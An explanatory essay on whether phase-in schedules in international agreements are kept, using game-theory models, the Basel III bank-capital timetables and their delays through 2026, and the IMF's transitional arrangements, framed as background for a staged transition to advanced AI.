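# Do phase-in schedules in international agreements hold, and what do they predict for a staged transition to advanced AI?

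## What is a phase-in schedule, and why would governments keep one?

A phase-in schedule is a list of dated steps by which the parties to an agreement take on an obligation. A schedule for removing something, such as a tariff or a pollutant, is usually called a phase-out, but it works the same way. Governments have written such schedules into agreements on bank capital, trade, industrial chemicals and nuclear weapons, and current proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI use them too. The founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund in 1945 contained transitional arrangements, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance*, and so did the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. START, the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, spread the cuts over seven years, in phases of three,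 two and two years.

A phase-in schedule is easy for a government to sign because the hard part comes later and often falls to a successor. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Helfer groups phasing-in with reservations, escape clauses and rights of withdrawal. All of these make a treaty easier to join by limiting what a state risks if things turn out badly, but they can also make it easier to do nothing.

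### The parts of a schedule

In an invented example, forty governments agree to remove a toxic additive from house paint within ten years. Each country's *baseline*, the level from which later cuts are measured, is its average yearly use over the three years before signature. The steps are as follows.

| Year | Ceiling on use, as a share of the baseline | Further cut | What brings the step into effect |
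|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | none (a freeze) | the date |
| 4 | 80% | 20 points | the date |
| 7 | 60% | 20 points | the date |
| 10 | 5% | 55 points | the date, if an expert panel has by then certified a safe substitute |

A country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes may use 800 tonnes from year 4 and 50 tonnes from year 10. Those last 50 tonnes, for restoring old buildings, are the *end state*, the permanent limit after the final step. The steps in years 2, 4 and 7 have *calendar triggers*, so they take effect on a fixed date whatever else has happened. The year 10 step also has a *condition trigger*, so it doesn't bind any country until the panel has found a substitute. The schedule is *back-loaded* because more than half of the total cut comes in the last step. That step probably also includes the most expensive cuts, since manufacturers will replace the additive first where doing so is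 easy.

Other clauses can move the dates. Poorer signatories have a *grace period* of five years before each step binds them. Any party in difficulty may ask for an *extension*, a later date that the others grant by the agreement's own procedure, which here is a three-quarters vote. Under a *review clause*, all forty governments meet in year 6 to decide whether the remaining steps still make sense. *Verification* is how the parties check on one another. It might be only a yearly report that each government writes about itself, or it might include customs records from the countries that export the additive and inspectors who buy paint in shops and test it.

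A step in such a schedule has four possible outcomes. It is *kept* if the party's use was really at or below the ceiling on the date. It is *kept early* if the party reached that level ahead of time, which may mean that the agreement worked fast or that the country was heading there anyway. It is *postponed* if the date passes without the change, whether the other parties granted an extension or the government missed the deadline. It is *gamed* if the party met the wording but avoided the change. Suppose a government expects the agreement and encourages its paint makers to stock up during the three baseline years, so that the recorded average is 1,250 tonnes when normal use was 1,000. The year-4 ceiling, at 80 per cent of the baseline, is then 1,000 tonnes. The country can meet it without reducing its normal use, and an inspector who checks only the year-4 figure will record the step as kept.

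### Why agree to steps at all

The familiar reason for a phase-in is the cost of adjustment. Paint makers have to reformulate products and retool factories, and some of their workers have to find other jobs. Mussa's *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization* showed that this reason is weaker than it sounds, at least for a small country opening its own market. If prices are right and nothing else distorts people's choices, the owners and workers who bear the cost of moving will choose a sensible pace, and lowering the tariff slowly only gives them the wrong price for longer. Some distortions do justify a gradual cut, but others call for different remedies. A government that says its industry needs time therefore also has to explain what would go wrong if the industry faced the final rule at once.

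A government that signed sincerely can still miss a deadline because it lacks the capacity to comply. Chayes and Chayes observe that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere. Cutting sulphur dioxide by 30% is harder because most of it comes from power stations and drivers rather than the state itself. The government must pass a law, write regulations, hire people who understand them and then enforce them, and it will be late if it lacks the staff or the money.

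Extra time can also persuade states to join an agreement. Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, lists delayed schedules and different base years among the privileges that environmental agreements offer to some countries, mostly poorer ones. She hypothesizes that such privileges bring in more states and improve compliance, but also make the agreement worse at solving the problem, because the obligations are weaker and the countries that enjoy a privilege will lobby to keep it.

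The last reason is that a government may not know whether its partner will keep a promise, and may prefer to find out while little is at stake.

### When the next step is worth taking

No court or police force can make a sovereign state take the next step, so the agreement has to be worth more to the state than breaking it. In the simplest case a party takes a step as long as its cost now is below the value of the future cooperation that it would lose by refusing. Let *C* be the cost of the step, *B* the yearly benefit of continued cooperation, and *δ* (the discount factor) the worth today of one unit of benefit next year. Let *p* be the probability that the others notice a breach and stop cooperating. The party takes the step if

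*C* < *p* × *δB* / (1 − *δ*).

Suppose cooperation brings a country 5 units a year, and the country values each year's benefit at 0.9 of the previous year's. Future cooperation is then worth 45 units, so if a breach is certain to be detected, the country will carry out a step that loses it 30 units. A more impatient government, with a discount factor of 0.8, values the same future at only 20 units and refuses. The patient government also refuses if its partners have only an even chance of detecting a breach, because its expected loss from breaching falls to 22.5 units. It will carry out this step only if the chance of detection exceeds two in three. Verification therefore directly affects the decision whether to comply, as well as settling disputes about past conduct.

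A step costing 60 fails this test even with perfect inspection, and moving it from year 1 to year 10 does not by itself help, because the government would collect nine years of benefits and then still find the step not worth taking. Delay helps only if something changes in the meantime: a substitute gets cheaper, workers leave the affected industry, officials learn the job, or cooperation becomes worth more. Much of the theory of gradual cooperation is about what those changes might be.

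### Starting small

One possible reason to keep a phase-in schedule is that it lets a government learn whether its partner is honest. Suppose a government thinks its partner is honest with probability 0.7. If it opens fully, it gains 40 if the partner is honest and loses 100 if not. The expected value is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100, or −2, so a careful government stays out.

The government could instead start with a trial at one tenth of the stakes. The trial gains 4 or loses 10, an average loss of 0.2, but it also reveals which sort of partner this is. With probability 0.7 the partner passes, and the government goes on to the full arrangement, now certain to gain 40. That prospect is worth 28 in advance. Ignoring discounting, the trial and the full arrangement together are worth 27.8, compared with −2 for going straight to the full arrangement.

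Contrary to the assumption above, a patient cheater behaves well in the trial and waits for the largest step. If a cheater gains 10 by betraying in the trial and 100 by betraying afterwards, waiting is better for any cheater that values a gain in the next period at more than a tenth of the same gain now, and few governments are too impatient to do so. If every cheater waits, passing the trial doesn't help the government tell cheaters from honest partners. The government gains 4 from a well-behaved partner during the trial, then faces the same gamble as it would have without one, worth −2. If half of the cheaters are patient, the two stages together are worth 14.9.

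Smaller increases in the stakes make waiting to cheat less attractive. If the stakes grow by a quarter at each step, a cheater with a discount factor of 0.8 gains nothing by waiting for the next step. But going from one tenth of full stakes to full stakes then takes eleven steps, and any benefit from complying in the meantime means the steps must be even smaller to remove the incentive to wait. A back-loaded schedule makes waiting more attractive because it leaves the largest increases until the end.

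Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) models two partners who are unsure of each other. They jointly choose the stakes of their relationship and decide in each period whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and good and bad types separate quickly. Two good partners can always get cooperation going, however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. With the numbers above, a small enough trial makes the arrangement worthwhile even if only one partner in ten is honest. A trial at one tenth of the stakes makes the whole worth −4.6, but a trial at one hundredth makes it worth about 3.1, again provided that the cheaters reveal themselves during the trial. However, a smaller trial also gives cheaters more reason to behave honestly until it ends.

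The quick separation also depends on the rules for renegotiation. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) uses a strict condition on renegotiation to single out one outcome, and the separation is not quick there. Most treaties let their parties reopen the dates, so the slower and less clear learning in that outcome is probably closer to what happens in diplomacy.

Trials test ability better than they test intentions. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson 1999), firms place a trial order or run a pilot project to learn whether a supplier in a less developed country can handle a large order. During a pilot, a supplier can hide bad intentions more easily than an inability to make the goods. For the same reason, the other parties to a treaty probably learn more from an early step about a government's competence than about its intentions.

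### Steps that change the next step

A step can also change what a government wants. *A Theory of Gradual Trade Liberalization* (Staiger, 1994) models two countries that would both be better off with free trade but are each tempted to raise tariffs again. The temptation is strongest while many workers still have skills that earn extra pay only in the protected industry, because a higher tariff turns part of what would otherwise be waste into income for them. A modest first cut moves some of these workers into other jobs, where their old skills have a fixed chance of lapsing in each period. Once those skills lapse, their government gains less from breaking the promise. The two countries can then sustain a lower tariff than before, and each round of cuts makes the next one possible in the same way.

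In Staiger's model, tariffs go back up if governments lose the political will for further rounds, because the expected gains from those rounds were part of what made the last cut worth honouring. This implies that cancelling the later steps of a phase-in schedule can undo earlier ones. Staiger acknowledges that the model omits the possibility that growing export industries might build up protected skills of their own and halt the tariff cuts. It also omits the motive that workers in the shrinking industry have to organise and stop their colleagues from leaving.

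Governments can raise tariffs again, but restoring a dismantled missile or a scrapped fishing fleet is much harder. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two parties who can raise their level of cooperation or hold it steady but never lower it. Irreversible steps protect each side against backsliding, but they also remove the usual punishment, because a party that has destroyed its weapons cannot respond to a breach by rearming. It can only withhold its next step. Neither party can therefore safely take all its steps at once, because it would have nothing left to withhold.

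In Lockwood and Thomas's numerical example, each side loses half the square of its own cooperation level and gains the other's level in full. Full cooperation is a level of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best path the two sides can sustain starts at 0.4 and goes on to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, rising towards 0.8 without reaching it. Lockwood and Thomas prove that whenever payoffs vary smoothly, the path levels off short of full cooperation for any given degree of patience, though the gap shrinks as patience grows. This happens because, near full cooperation, another joint step adds very little to either side's welfare, while a side that skips its share of the step still avoids the full loss from it.

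Taken strictly, the model implies that any schedule with a known last step will break down. Governments have no later step to withhold if someone skips the last one, so the last step fails, and the step before it then loses its support too. In practice, governments can usually withhold something else, such as trade or aid, and few steps are wholly irreversible. Still, a treaty made up of irreversible steps needs some benefit that continues after the final date.

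### Escape clauses

All of this assumes that governments know how hard each step will be, but a recession or an election can make a step that looked easy impossible. The usual remedy is an escape clause, which Rosendorff and Milner (2001) define in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* as any provision that lets a country suspend a concession without violating the agreement or ending it. They find that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting when leaders cannot foresee domestic pressure, provided that using the clause carries some penalty.

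Suppose, as before, that a government values future cooperation at 45, and that compliance costs it 5 in an ordinary year and 60 in a crisis. Without an escape clause, it leaves the agreement at the first crisis. If it can suspend its obligation for a price of 20, it complies in ordinary years, pays during the crisis and then resumes compliance. At a price of 3, it would use the clause every year and the agreement would not constrain it. At a price of 50, it would rather leave. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, negotiators settle on an intermediate price. Under the old world trade rules, for example, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation.

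Unlike an escape clause, an extension openly moves the deadline and usually needs the other governments' permission. If permission is easy to get and carries no penalty, then by the same reasoning, governments will keep asking. Helfer describes a similar balance for the right to withdraw altogether. In a sample of 142 treaties he cites, 60% had an exit clause, most commonly with six or twelve months' notice. If the paint agreement allowed withdrawal with a year's notice, a government could take all the cheap steps, benefit from its partners' restraint for nine years and leave before the expensive one.

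### Good compliance, or easy promises?

There is little data on how often states keep their treaty obligations, though confident claims about it are common. Chayes and Chayes think it sensible to assume that states tend to comply. They acknowledge that this is an assumption and that nobody could prove it or its opposite with statistics. In its favour, they point out that governments seldom have time to reassess every commitment, that a treaty already reflects the interests of the states that negotiated it, and that officials feel bound by law much as other people do.

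Chayes and Chayes argue that states usually fall short because the wording was ambiguous, they lacked the capacity to comply, or the change took longer than expected, and seldom out of defiance. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help. The time a change takes is the cause most relevant to phase-in schedules, because honest parties can look like cheats when judged halfway through a long transition. Chayes and Chayes's remedies are assistance, better procedures for settling disputes, and openness about what each party is doing. They would also tolerate some slippage, as the police do with drivers a little above the speed limit.

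However, governments can also take advantage of ambiguity. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection from Japan, US trade lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Chayes and Chayes present this as a normal way of working within an unclear rule, but it looks much like gaming as defined above.

In the main reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but argue that this shows little. They give the analogy of a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that cut rehearsals than in one that didn't, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra that rehearses less may simply have chosen easier music. States likewise mostly choose treaties they can keep. The important measure is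 a treaty's *depth*, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the whaling convention complied fully with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

As a treaty requires deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would otherwise set tariffs of 100% and that value the next period at 0.95 of the present one. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Threatening to return to them permanently, the strongest threat of this kind, sustains a cut of at most about 37%. By this reasoning, a schedule whose steps get deeper while its penalty stays the same will be weakest at the end.

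The two camps interpret the same cases differently. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on the oil that tankers discharged at sea had little effect. Governments then began to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, and nearly all owners installed them despite the expense. Supporters of the cooperative approach credit the visibility of the equipment. Downs and colleagues respond that a tanker without the right certificate could be held in port at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Both were surely needed, since ports cannot detain ships for violations that nobody can detect, and detection would not deter owners if their ships could sail anyway.

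The critics' case also has weaknesses. A treaty's depth is measured against what states would have done without it, and Downs and colleagues admit that their ways of estimating this are crude. They concede that a few deep arms agreements from the end of the Cold War had little enforcement, though the collapse of the Soviet system makes these hard to judge. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more compliance than all dispute settlement and enforcement together. A government may therefore keep a step that was once demanding because such changes have made it easier.

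Downs and colleagues suggest that the best test is to follow one policy area as its rules tighten. A phase-in schedule comes close to this, because the parties and much of the wording stay the same while each step becomes more demanding. If Chayes and Chayes are right, lapses should come mainly from unclear rules or from governments short of money or staff, and should become rarer as governments get help and the rules become clearer. If Downs and colleagues are right, even rich and competent governments will keep to the easy steps and miss the demanding ones, unless penalties have grown to match or compliance has become easier in the meantime.

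## Did banks and their regulators keep the Basel III timetable?

Bank regulation allows the comparison that Downs and colleagues recommend, because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed two rounds of rules, each with dated steps, for largely the same banks. The Committee is a body of central banks and bank supervisors with its secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. It wrote both rounds, together known as Basel III, after the financial crisis of 2007–09. According to Eurofi (2024), a European forum on financial policy, the first round made banks hold more and better capital, borrow less relative to it and keep more liquid assets. The second, which the Committee finished in 2017, deals with how banks measure their risks.

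The Basel Committee has no legal power over any bank. According to ECB Banking Supervision, the euro area's bank supervisor, the system relies on members' commitment to turn what they agreed in Basel into their own binding law, and on peer review of the results. The timetable therefore set deadlines for governments to pass the rules and for banks to meet them. Banks met the main capital deadlines years early, but governments missed several of theirs, and were much later in the second round than in the first.

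### The 2010 timetable

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The best kind is common equity, meaning shares and retained profits. The rules set a minimum for common equity as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. If a bank has lent €100 billion and the average risk weight is 50%, its risk-weighted assets are €50 billion, and a 7% requirement means it needs at least €3.5 billion of common equity.

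The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee agreed on the capital steps on 12 September 2010. They raised the minimum for common equity from 2% to 4.5% and added a "conservation buffer" of 2.5% (BIS, *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital*, 2010). A bank may draw on the buffer in bad times, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The table shows the steps, including the liquidity ratio as the governors revised it in 2013.

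| From 1 January | Minimum common equity | Added buffer | Total | Share of deductions applied | Liquidity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | – | 3.5% | – | – |
| 2014 | 4.0% | – | 4.0% | 20% | – |
| 2015 | 4.5% | – | 4.5% | 40% | 60% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 60% | 70% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 100% | 90% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 100% | 100% |

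Every step was due on a set date, unlike entry to the euro, which required a country to pass economic tests. The steps were also nearly equal in size, so the schedule was not back-loaded like the paint agreement.

The column on deductions matters because phasing them in let banks report higher capital ratios than they would have under the final rules. Banks had been counting as capital some items that tend to lose their value in a crisis, such as tax credits that are useful only to a bank that makes profits. The new rules subtracted these a fifth at a time. Take a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €8 billion of common equity, €3 billion of which must eventually be deducted. In 2015 it subtracts only 40% of that €3 billion, or €1.2 billion, and reports a ratio of 6.8%, well above the 4.5% minimum. With the full deduction, its ratio would be 5%, two percentage points below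 the 2019 standard. Real banks also had lower ratios under the final rules. According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2013), the average ratio of large international banks at the end of 2012 was 11.4% under the rules then in force and 9.2% under the final ones.

Governments were supposed to have the capital rules in national law by 1 January 2013. Most had done so by the end of that year, according to the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022). The net stable funding ratio, a rule on long-term funding, was due in 2018, but most jurisdictions did not apply it until after 2019.

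The governors themselves moved the deadline for the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. The 2010 timetable introduced the ratio in 2015 with no intermediate steps. In January 2013 the governors decided that it would start at 60% in 2015 and reach 100% only in 2019, according to BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses revised liquidity standard*. They also allowed more kinds of asset to count and changed some of the assumptions about withdrawals. They explained, in BIS's *Speaking note from a press conference following a meeting of the GHOS*, that the new standard should not hinder banks in financing the economic recovery.

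The new definition of the liquidity coverage ratio helped banks meet the requirement more than the later deadline did. The Basel Committee calculated that, with the same holdings at the end of 2012, large banks averaged 95% under the 2010 definition and 119% under the new one. Under the new definition, 68% of the 222 banks in the sample were already at 100%, so the four extra years helped about a third of them. Most countries then introduced the ratio on the revised date.

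### Why banks finished early

Every six months the Committee collects figures from a sample of banks through their national supervisors and calculates what the banks' ratios would be if the final rules already applied in full. This removes the boost that the phase-in gives to reported ratios. The Committee also calculates the shortfall, which is how much more common equity banks below the final level would need to reach it. For large international banks that level is 7%, plus a surcharge for banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide.

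The large banks' shortfall against the 2019 level fell from €485.6 billion in June 2011 to €115 billion at the end of 2012, a year in which the same banks earned €419.4 billion after tax. The Basel Committee (2015) put the shortfall at €3.9 billion for June 2014. Its next release reported that all the large banks in the sample had reached the 2019 level by 31 December 2014, four years before they had to. GlobalCapital's *Fitch sees banks hit Basel III ratios early* reports that the rating agency Fitch looked only at banks subject to the surcharge and found that, as a group, they were five years ahead of schedule.

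The banks supplied these figures voluntarily and in confidence, and many large banks use their own models to calculate risk weights. A bank can therefore improve its ratio by lowering its estimate of how risky its assets are. However, *How have banks adjusted to higher capital requirements? (2013)*, a study of 82 large banks in the BIS's quarterly review, found that retained profits accounted for most of the rise in ratios from 2009 to 2012, and that falling risk weights played a smaller part. Banks had kept more profit by paying lower dividends and charging borrowers a wider margin.

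Investors gave banks a reason to move early. They could see the final standard in 2010 and ask each bank how far it was from meeting it, so meeting only the current year's ratio did little to help a bank that needed to borrow. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, predicted in 2010 that some banks would make "a competitive judgement" to raise capital early, as GlobalCapital's *Don’t impose new capital rules too fast, banks warn* reported. The Basel Committee's evaluation later found that banks complying with Basel III paid less for both debt and equity, and that the saving was larger for those that had started with less capital. In the previous section's inequality, this saving offset part of *C*, the cost of the step, so it mattered much less whether other governments would punish a breach.

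Regulators also pushed banks to move early. Under the 2010 agreement, banks with capital between the minimum and the full 7% were to hold back profits, and national authorities could shorten the transition. The evaluation also treats banks as typically starting to adjust when a draft national rule is published, well before the rule takes effect.

The early finish makes Basel III's contribution to the improvement look more certain than it is. Average common equity ratios rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% in 2021. To separate the effect of the rules from other influences, the evaluation compares banks that were weak when their regulator announced the rules with banks that were strong. A bank that started one percentage point lower gained about 0.18 points more over the next five years. The difference is real but small compared with the general rise of six points, and weak banks would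 probably have caught up somewhat without new rules. Conditions were also easy, with steady growth, low interest rates and no banking crisis. Still, the 2010 schedule at least did not delay banks, which was the obvious danger of giving them until 2019.

### The 2017 package

The second part of Basel III addressed the problem of banks assessing their own risk. Its best-known element, the output floor, limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk model instead of the standard formula. Negotiators disagreed about how tightly to constrain models and settled on a floor of 72.5% (Bundesbank 2018). A bank's risk-weighted assets must therefore be at least 72.5% of what the standard formula would give.

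Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard formula and €55 billion under its own model. At a 7% requirement, it needs €3.85 billion of common equity under the model and about €5.1 billion under the full 72.5% floor. The floor was to rise yearly from 50% to 55, 60, 65, 70 and finally 72.5%, so it would not affect this bank for the first two years and would then raise its requirement a little in each of the next four.

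The original timetable ran from January 2022 to January 2027. In March 2020 the governors delayed every date by a year so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on the pandemic. The Basel Committee's *Basel III transitional arrangements, 2017-2028* therefore shows a start in 2023 and the full floor in 2028. This was a proper extension, because the body that had set the dates changed them once, for everyone, for a reason outside anyone's control. BIS (2025) dates the start of implementation to 1 January 2023, but none of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had the rules in force on that day.

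Cost does not easily explain the difference between the two rounds, because the average cost of the second is low. According to BIS's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*, the complete package would raise the minimum capital of large international banks by 1.7%, so a bank that must hold €100 billion would have to hold €101.7 billion. These banks already had common equity ratios of 14.1% on average, about twice the 7% that had looked demanding in 2010.

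Regions differ widely from this average, though, and the increase is concentrated in banks' trading business. Together, the risk-based changes raise capital requirements by 2.6%, before an offsetting fall in the leverage requirement. Of that, 1.7 percentage points come from new rules for market risk, the risk of losses on the bonds, shares and derivatives that a bank holds for trading. Clients can also easily move their trading from a bank in Paris to one in New York. The market-risk rules are the part of Basel III that the EU has repeatedly postponed.

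Investors also did less to push banks to comply this time. In 2010 they could compare every bank's capital ratio with a single benchmark, 7%. The 2017 package changes how banks calculate that ratio, and outsiders can hardly work out the new figure without access to a bank's trading positions. A bank that adopted the new method early would report a lower ratio than its rivals without being any weaker.

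### How one delay led to the next

The United States published its proposed version in July 2023. It went beyond the international minimum in several places and would have raised capital requirements for large banks by a double-digit percentage. The banks fought it hard in what was still a domestic dispute, and in September 2024 the regulators confirmed that they would make "broad material changes".

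The EU had meanwhile passed a law that applied most of the package from 1 January 2025 and let the European Commission, the EU's executive, postpone the market-risk rules or amend them for a limited time. The Commission promptly used this power in 2024, moving those rules to January 2026 to keep in step with other major jurisdictions. In January 2025 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority moved its start for the whole package from 2026 to 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans. Five months later the Commission proposed delaying the market-risk rules again, to January 2027. *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (European Commission, 2025) cites "further delays" in "some major global jurisdictions". Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, called hesitation elsewhere worrying and said that the EU would not join a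 race to the bottom.

The UK then delayed until January 2028 the part of its market-risk rules that covers banks' internal models. On 4 June 2026 the Commission issued amendments that soften the EU's market-risk rules from January 2027 to the end of 2029. The accounting firm KPMG describes both changes as steps to level the playing field. *Basel III Endgame, Take Two*, by the law firm Freshfields, also attributes the delays in the UK and the EU to the position in the United States.

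Each decision to wait in such a chain can be reasonable. Suppose a jurisdiction gains 3 if it and its main rival both apply a rule, loses 2 if it applies the rule alone, and gets nothing if it waits. It should go ahead if it thinks the rival is at least 40% likely to follow. At 80%, the expected gain is 2. If news from the rival lowers the estimate to 30%, going ahead means an expected loss of 0.5, so the jurisdiction waits, which lowers the rival's estimate in turn. Neither has changed its mind about whether the rule is a good one, but the calendar trigger has become a condition trigger, with the condition that the others go first.

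The EU seems to have meant what it said, because it applied the rest of the package in 2025 without waiting for other jurisdictions. Lending to households and local firms is harder to move abroad than trading, so the Commission evidently thought the EU could apply those rules alone. But the EU also faced no penalty for using its power to postpone. Rosendorff and Milner's escape clauses work because the country that uses one is penalized. The Commission needed only to adopt an act that the European Parliament and the member states did not block, and no other government could claim compensation.

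Chayes and Chayes's explanations fit this record badly. The market-risk rules were clear enough for the EU to put them into law, and the authorities that chose to delay them are among the best staffed in the world. Downs and colleagues would expect rich and competent governments to balk at demanding steps when there is no penalty for failing to take them. That is closer to what happened, except that this step was expensive only for a few banks in one business.

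American regulators rescinded the 2023 proposal on 19 March 2026 and issued a replacement that is compulsory for only nine banking groups. The earlier version covered every group with assets of $100 billion or more. Federal Reserve staff estimated that the new Basel rules, together with changes to the surcharge for the biggest banks and to the annual stress tests, would cut the largest banks' common equity requirements by 4.8%. In the breakdown reproduced by Freshfields, the Basel rules add 1.4%, the lower surcharge subtracts 3.8%, and the stress test changes subtract 4.3% and add back 1.9%.

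So the United States would adopt the last part of an agreement designed to strengthen banks, yet require them to hold less capital than before. That wouldn't in itself breach the agreement, since the cuts come largely from US rules that were stricter than Basel required. Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether the Basel portion of the proposals is faithful to the 2017 agreement. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, describes "modest deviations" from it. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposals, counted more than twenty material deviations, all of which would lower capital requirements.

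As of the first week of December 2026, the Federal Reserve's board had scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December, according to the official notice cited in Gayed (2026), *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. The proposal includes a five-year transition.

| | Most of the package | Market-risk rules | Output floor complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee's dates | January 2023 | January 2023 | January 2028 |
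| European Union | January 2025 | January 2027, softened for three years | January 2032 |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | January 2027; internal models January 2028 | January 2030 |
| United States | final vote due 10 December 2026 | same vote | not settled |

According to KPMG, the usual starting date outside these three was 2024 or 2025, which is a year or two late.

### Looking good on the reporting date

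Basel III also includes a cruder test, the leverage ratio, which requires a bank's Tier 1 capital to be at least 3% of its total assets and similar commitments. Tier 1 capital is common equity plus some instruments that resemble it. The assets are not weighted by risk, so a bank cannot improve the ratio by adjusting its risk model, but it can do so by reducing its assets for the day on which the ratio is measured.

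Repo, which is short-term lending against bonds, is the easiest business for a bank to shrink because much of it runs overnight. For example, a bank with €30 billion of Tier 1 capital and €1,050 billion of exposures would have a leverage ratio of 2.9%, below the 3% minimum. If it declined to renew €100 billion of repo loans on the last day of the quarter, it could report a ratio of 3.2% and make the loans again two days later. The bank would comply under a regulator that uses the last day's figure, as in much of Europe. The reported ratio would barely change if the regulator averaged daily figures over the quarter, as the United States does for assets on the balance sheet.

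The economist Benjamin Munyan's *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015) used confidential data and found that foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from the American repo market at each quarter-end, roughly a tenth of that market. The data begin in 2008, so the practice predates public reporting of the Basel ratio, which started in 2015. The new ratio gave banks another reason to continue. In 2019 the Basel Committee responded by having banks disclose daily averages for this kind of lending alongside the quarter-end figure.

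This window dressing does not overturn the finding that banks reached the capital standard early. The ratios rose mainly because capital did, and a bank cannot raise equity for a single day the way it can let a loan lapse overnight. However, a leverage ratio reported for 31 December may be accurate only for that day. The Basel Committee's evaluation is of limited help here because its empirical analysis excluded the effects on market intermediation, which includes repo.

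The Committee also wrote rules on margin for derivatives with the international body of securities regulators. These require two firms that trade derivatives without a clearing house to each set aside collateral in case the other fails. The rules were phased in by size, starting in September 2016 with firms that had more than €3 trillion of derivatives, measured by the face value of the contracts. The threshold then fell each year to €2.25 trillion, €1.5 trillion and €0.75 trillion. The last step, in 2020, was to lower it to €8 billion.

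That step would bring in many hundreds of funds, insurers and smaller banks, all needing new contracts and accounts at the same time, whereas the earlier steps had covered only a few dozen dealers. In 2019 the regulators added an intermediate step at €50 billion and moved the final one to 2021, then delayed both by a year because of the pandemic. The €8 billion threshold took effect in September 2022.

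A firm's size is measured as its average at the end of March, April and May, so a fund with €10 billion of contracts for most of the year could stay below the threshold by holding €7 billion on those three dates. A firm above the threshold can also avoid posting collateral by spreading its trades among more dealers, because none is due until the amount owed between two groups exceeds €50 million. It is hard to tell how many firms have done either because of the rule, since cancelling redundant contracts and using several dealers make sense anyway. Both can also reduce the danger that the rule was meant to address. The evidence of gaming is therefore much weaker here than for the leverage ratio.

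### What a bad grade costs

The Committee checks its members in two ways. It publishes a record of which standards each jurisdiction has adopted and when, so anyone can see who is late. Since 2012 it has also sent teams of officials from other member countries to compare national rules with the Basel text. The teams award one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. An authority can correct its rules before the team settles the grade, and several have done so. The reviews have probably had most of their effect through these corrections.

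The clearest test of whether a poor grade has consequences came in December 2014, when the reviewers found the EU materially non-compliant and the United States "largely compliant". One of their main objections to the EU's rules was an exemption that spares banks from holding capital against certain losses on derivatives with industrial companies, pension funds and governments. The EU faced no penalty for the grade, its banks kept their access to foreign markets, and the exemption survived in the law that the EU passed ten years later to implement the 2017 package.

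European officials have been just as firm about other departures, including the "Danish compromise", under which a bank that owns an insurer need not subtract the investment from its capital. GlobalCapital's *The never-ending journey* reports that they flatly refused to give it up, even though the Committee was likely to press for its removal. The reviewers can record a deviation and explain why it matters, but the government concerned decides whether to keep it. The United States will have the same choice if its final rules contain the deviations that Barr counted.

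## What happened when countries had to pass a test before the next stage?

The later Basel dates slipped because governments came to treat a fixed date as conditional on what their rivals did. Two older monetary agreements included conditions from the start. The founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund let members keep currency restrictions until they felt ready to give them up, with no final date, and many members took decades to give up the right to them. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set economic tests for joining the euro and a start date for the currency. The euro began on time, but some of its founding members had passed the tests only because the tests were read generously.

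### A transition without a last day

In 1945 most European governments rationed foreign currency. A British importer who owed dollars to an American supplier needed official permission to buy them. Article VIII of the IMF agreement forbids such restrictions on current payments, which include payments for goods, services, travel and interest. Many founding members could not comply at once, so Article XIV let them keep existing restrictions for a transitional period. Simmons (2000) points out in *International Law and State Behavior* that the agreement set no time limit for this period and no criteria for ending it.

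The negotiators expected the transition to last about five years, but they required only consultation after that. From March 1952, five years after the IMF began operations, any member that still had restrictions had to consult it every year about keeping them. The IMF could tell a member that it was time to drop a restriction only "in exceptional circumstances", although in 1947 it gave itself the power to decide what those words meant. Otherwise, each member could decide when to accept Article VIII.

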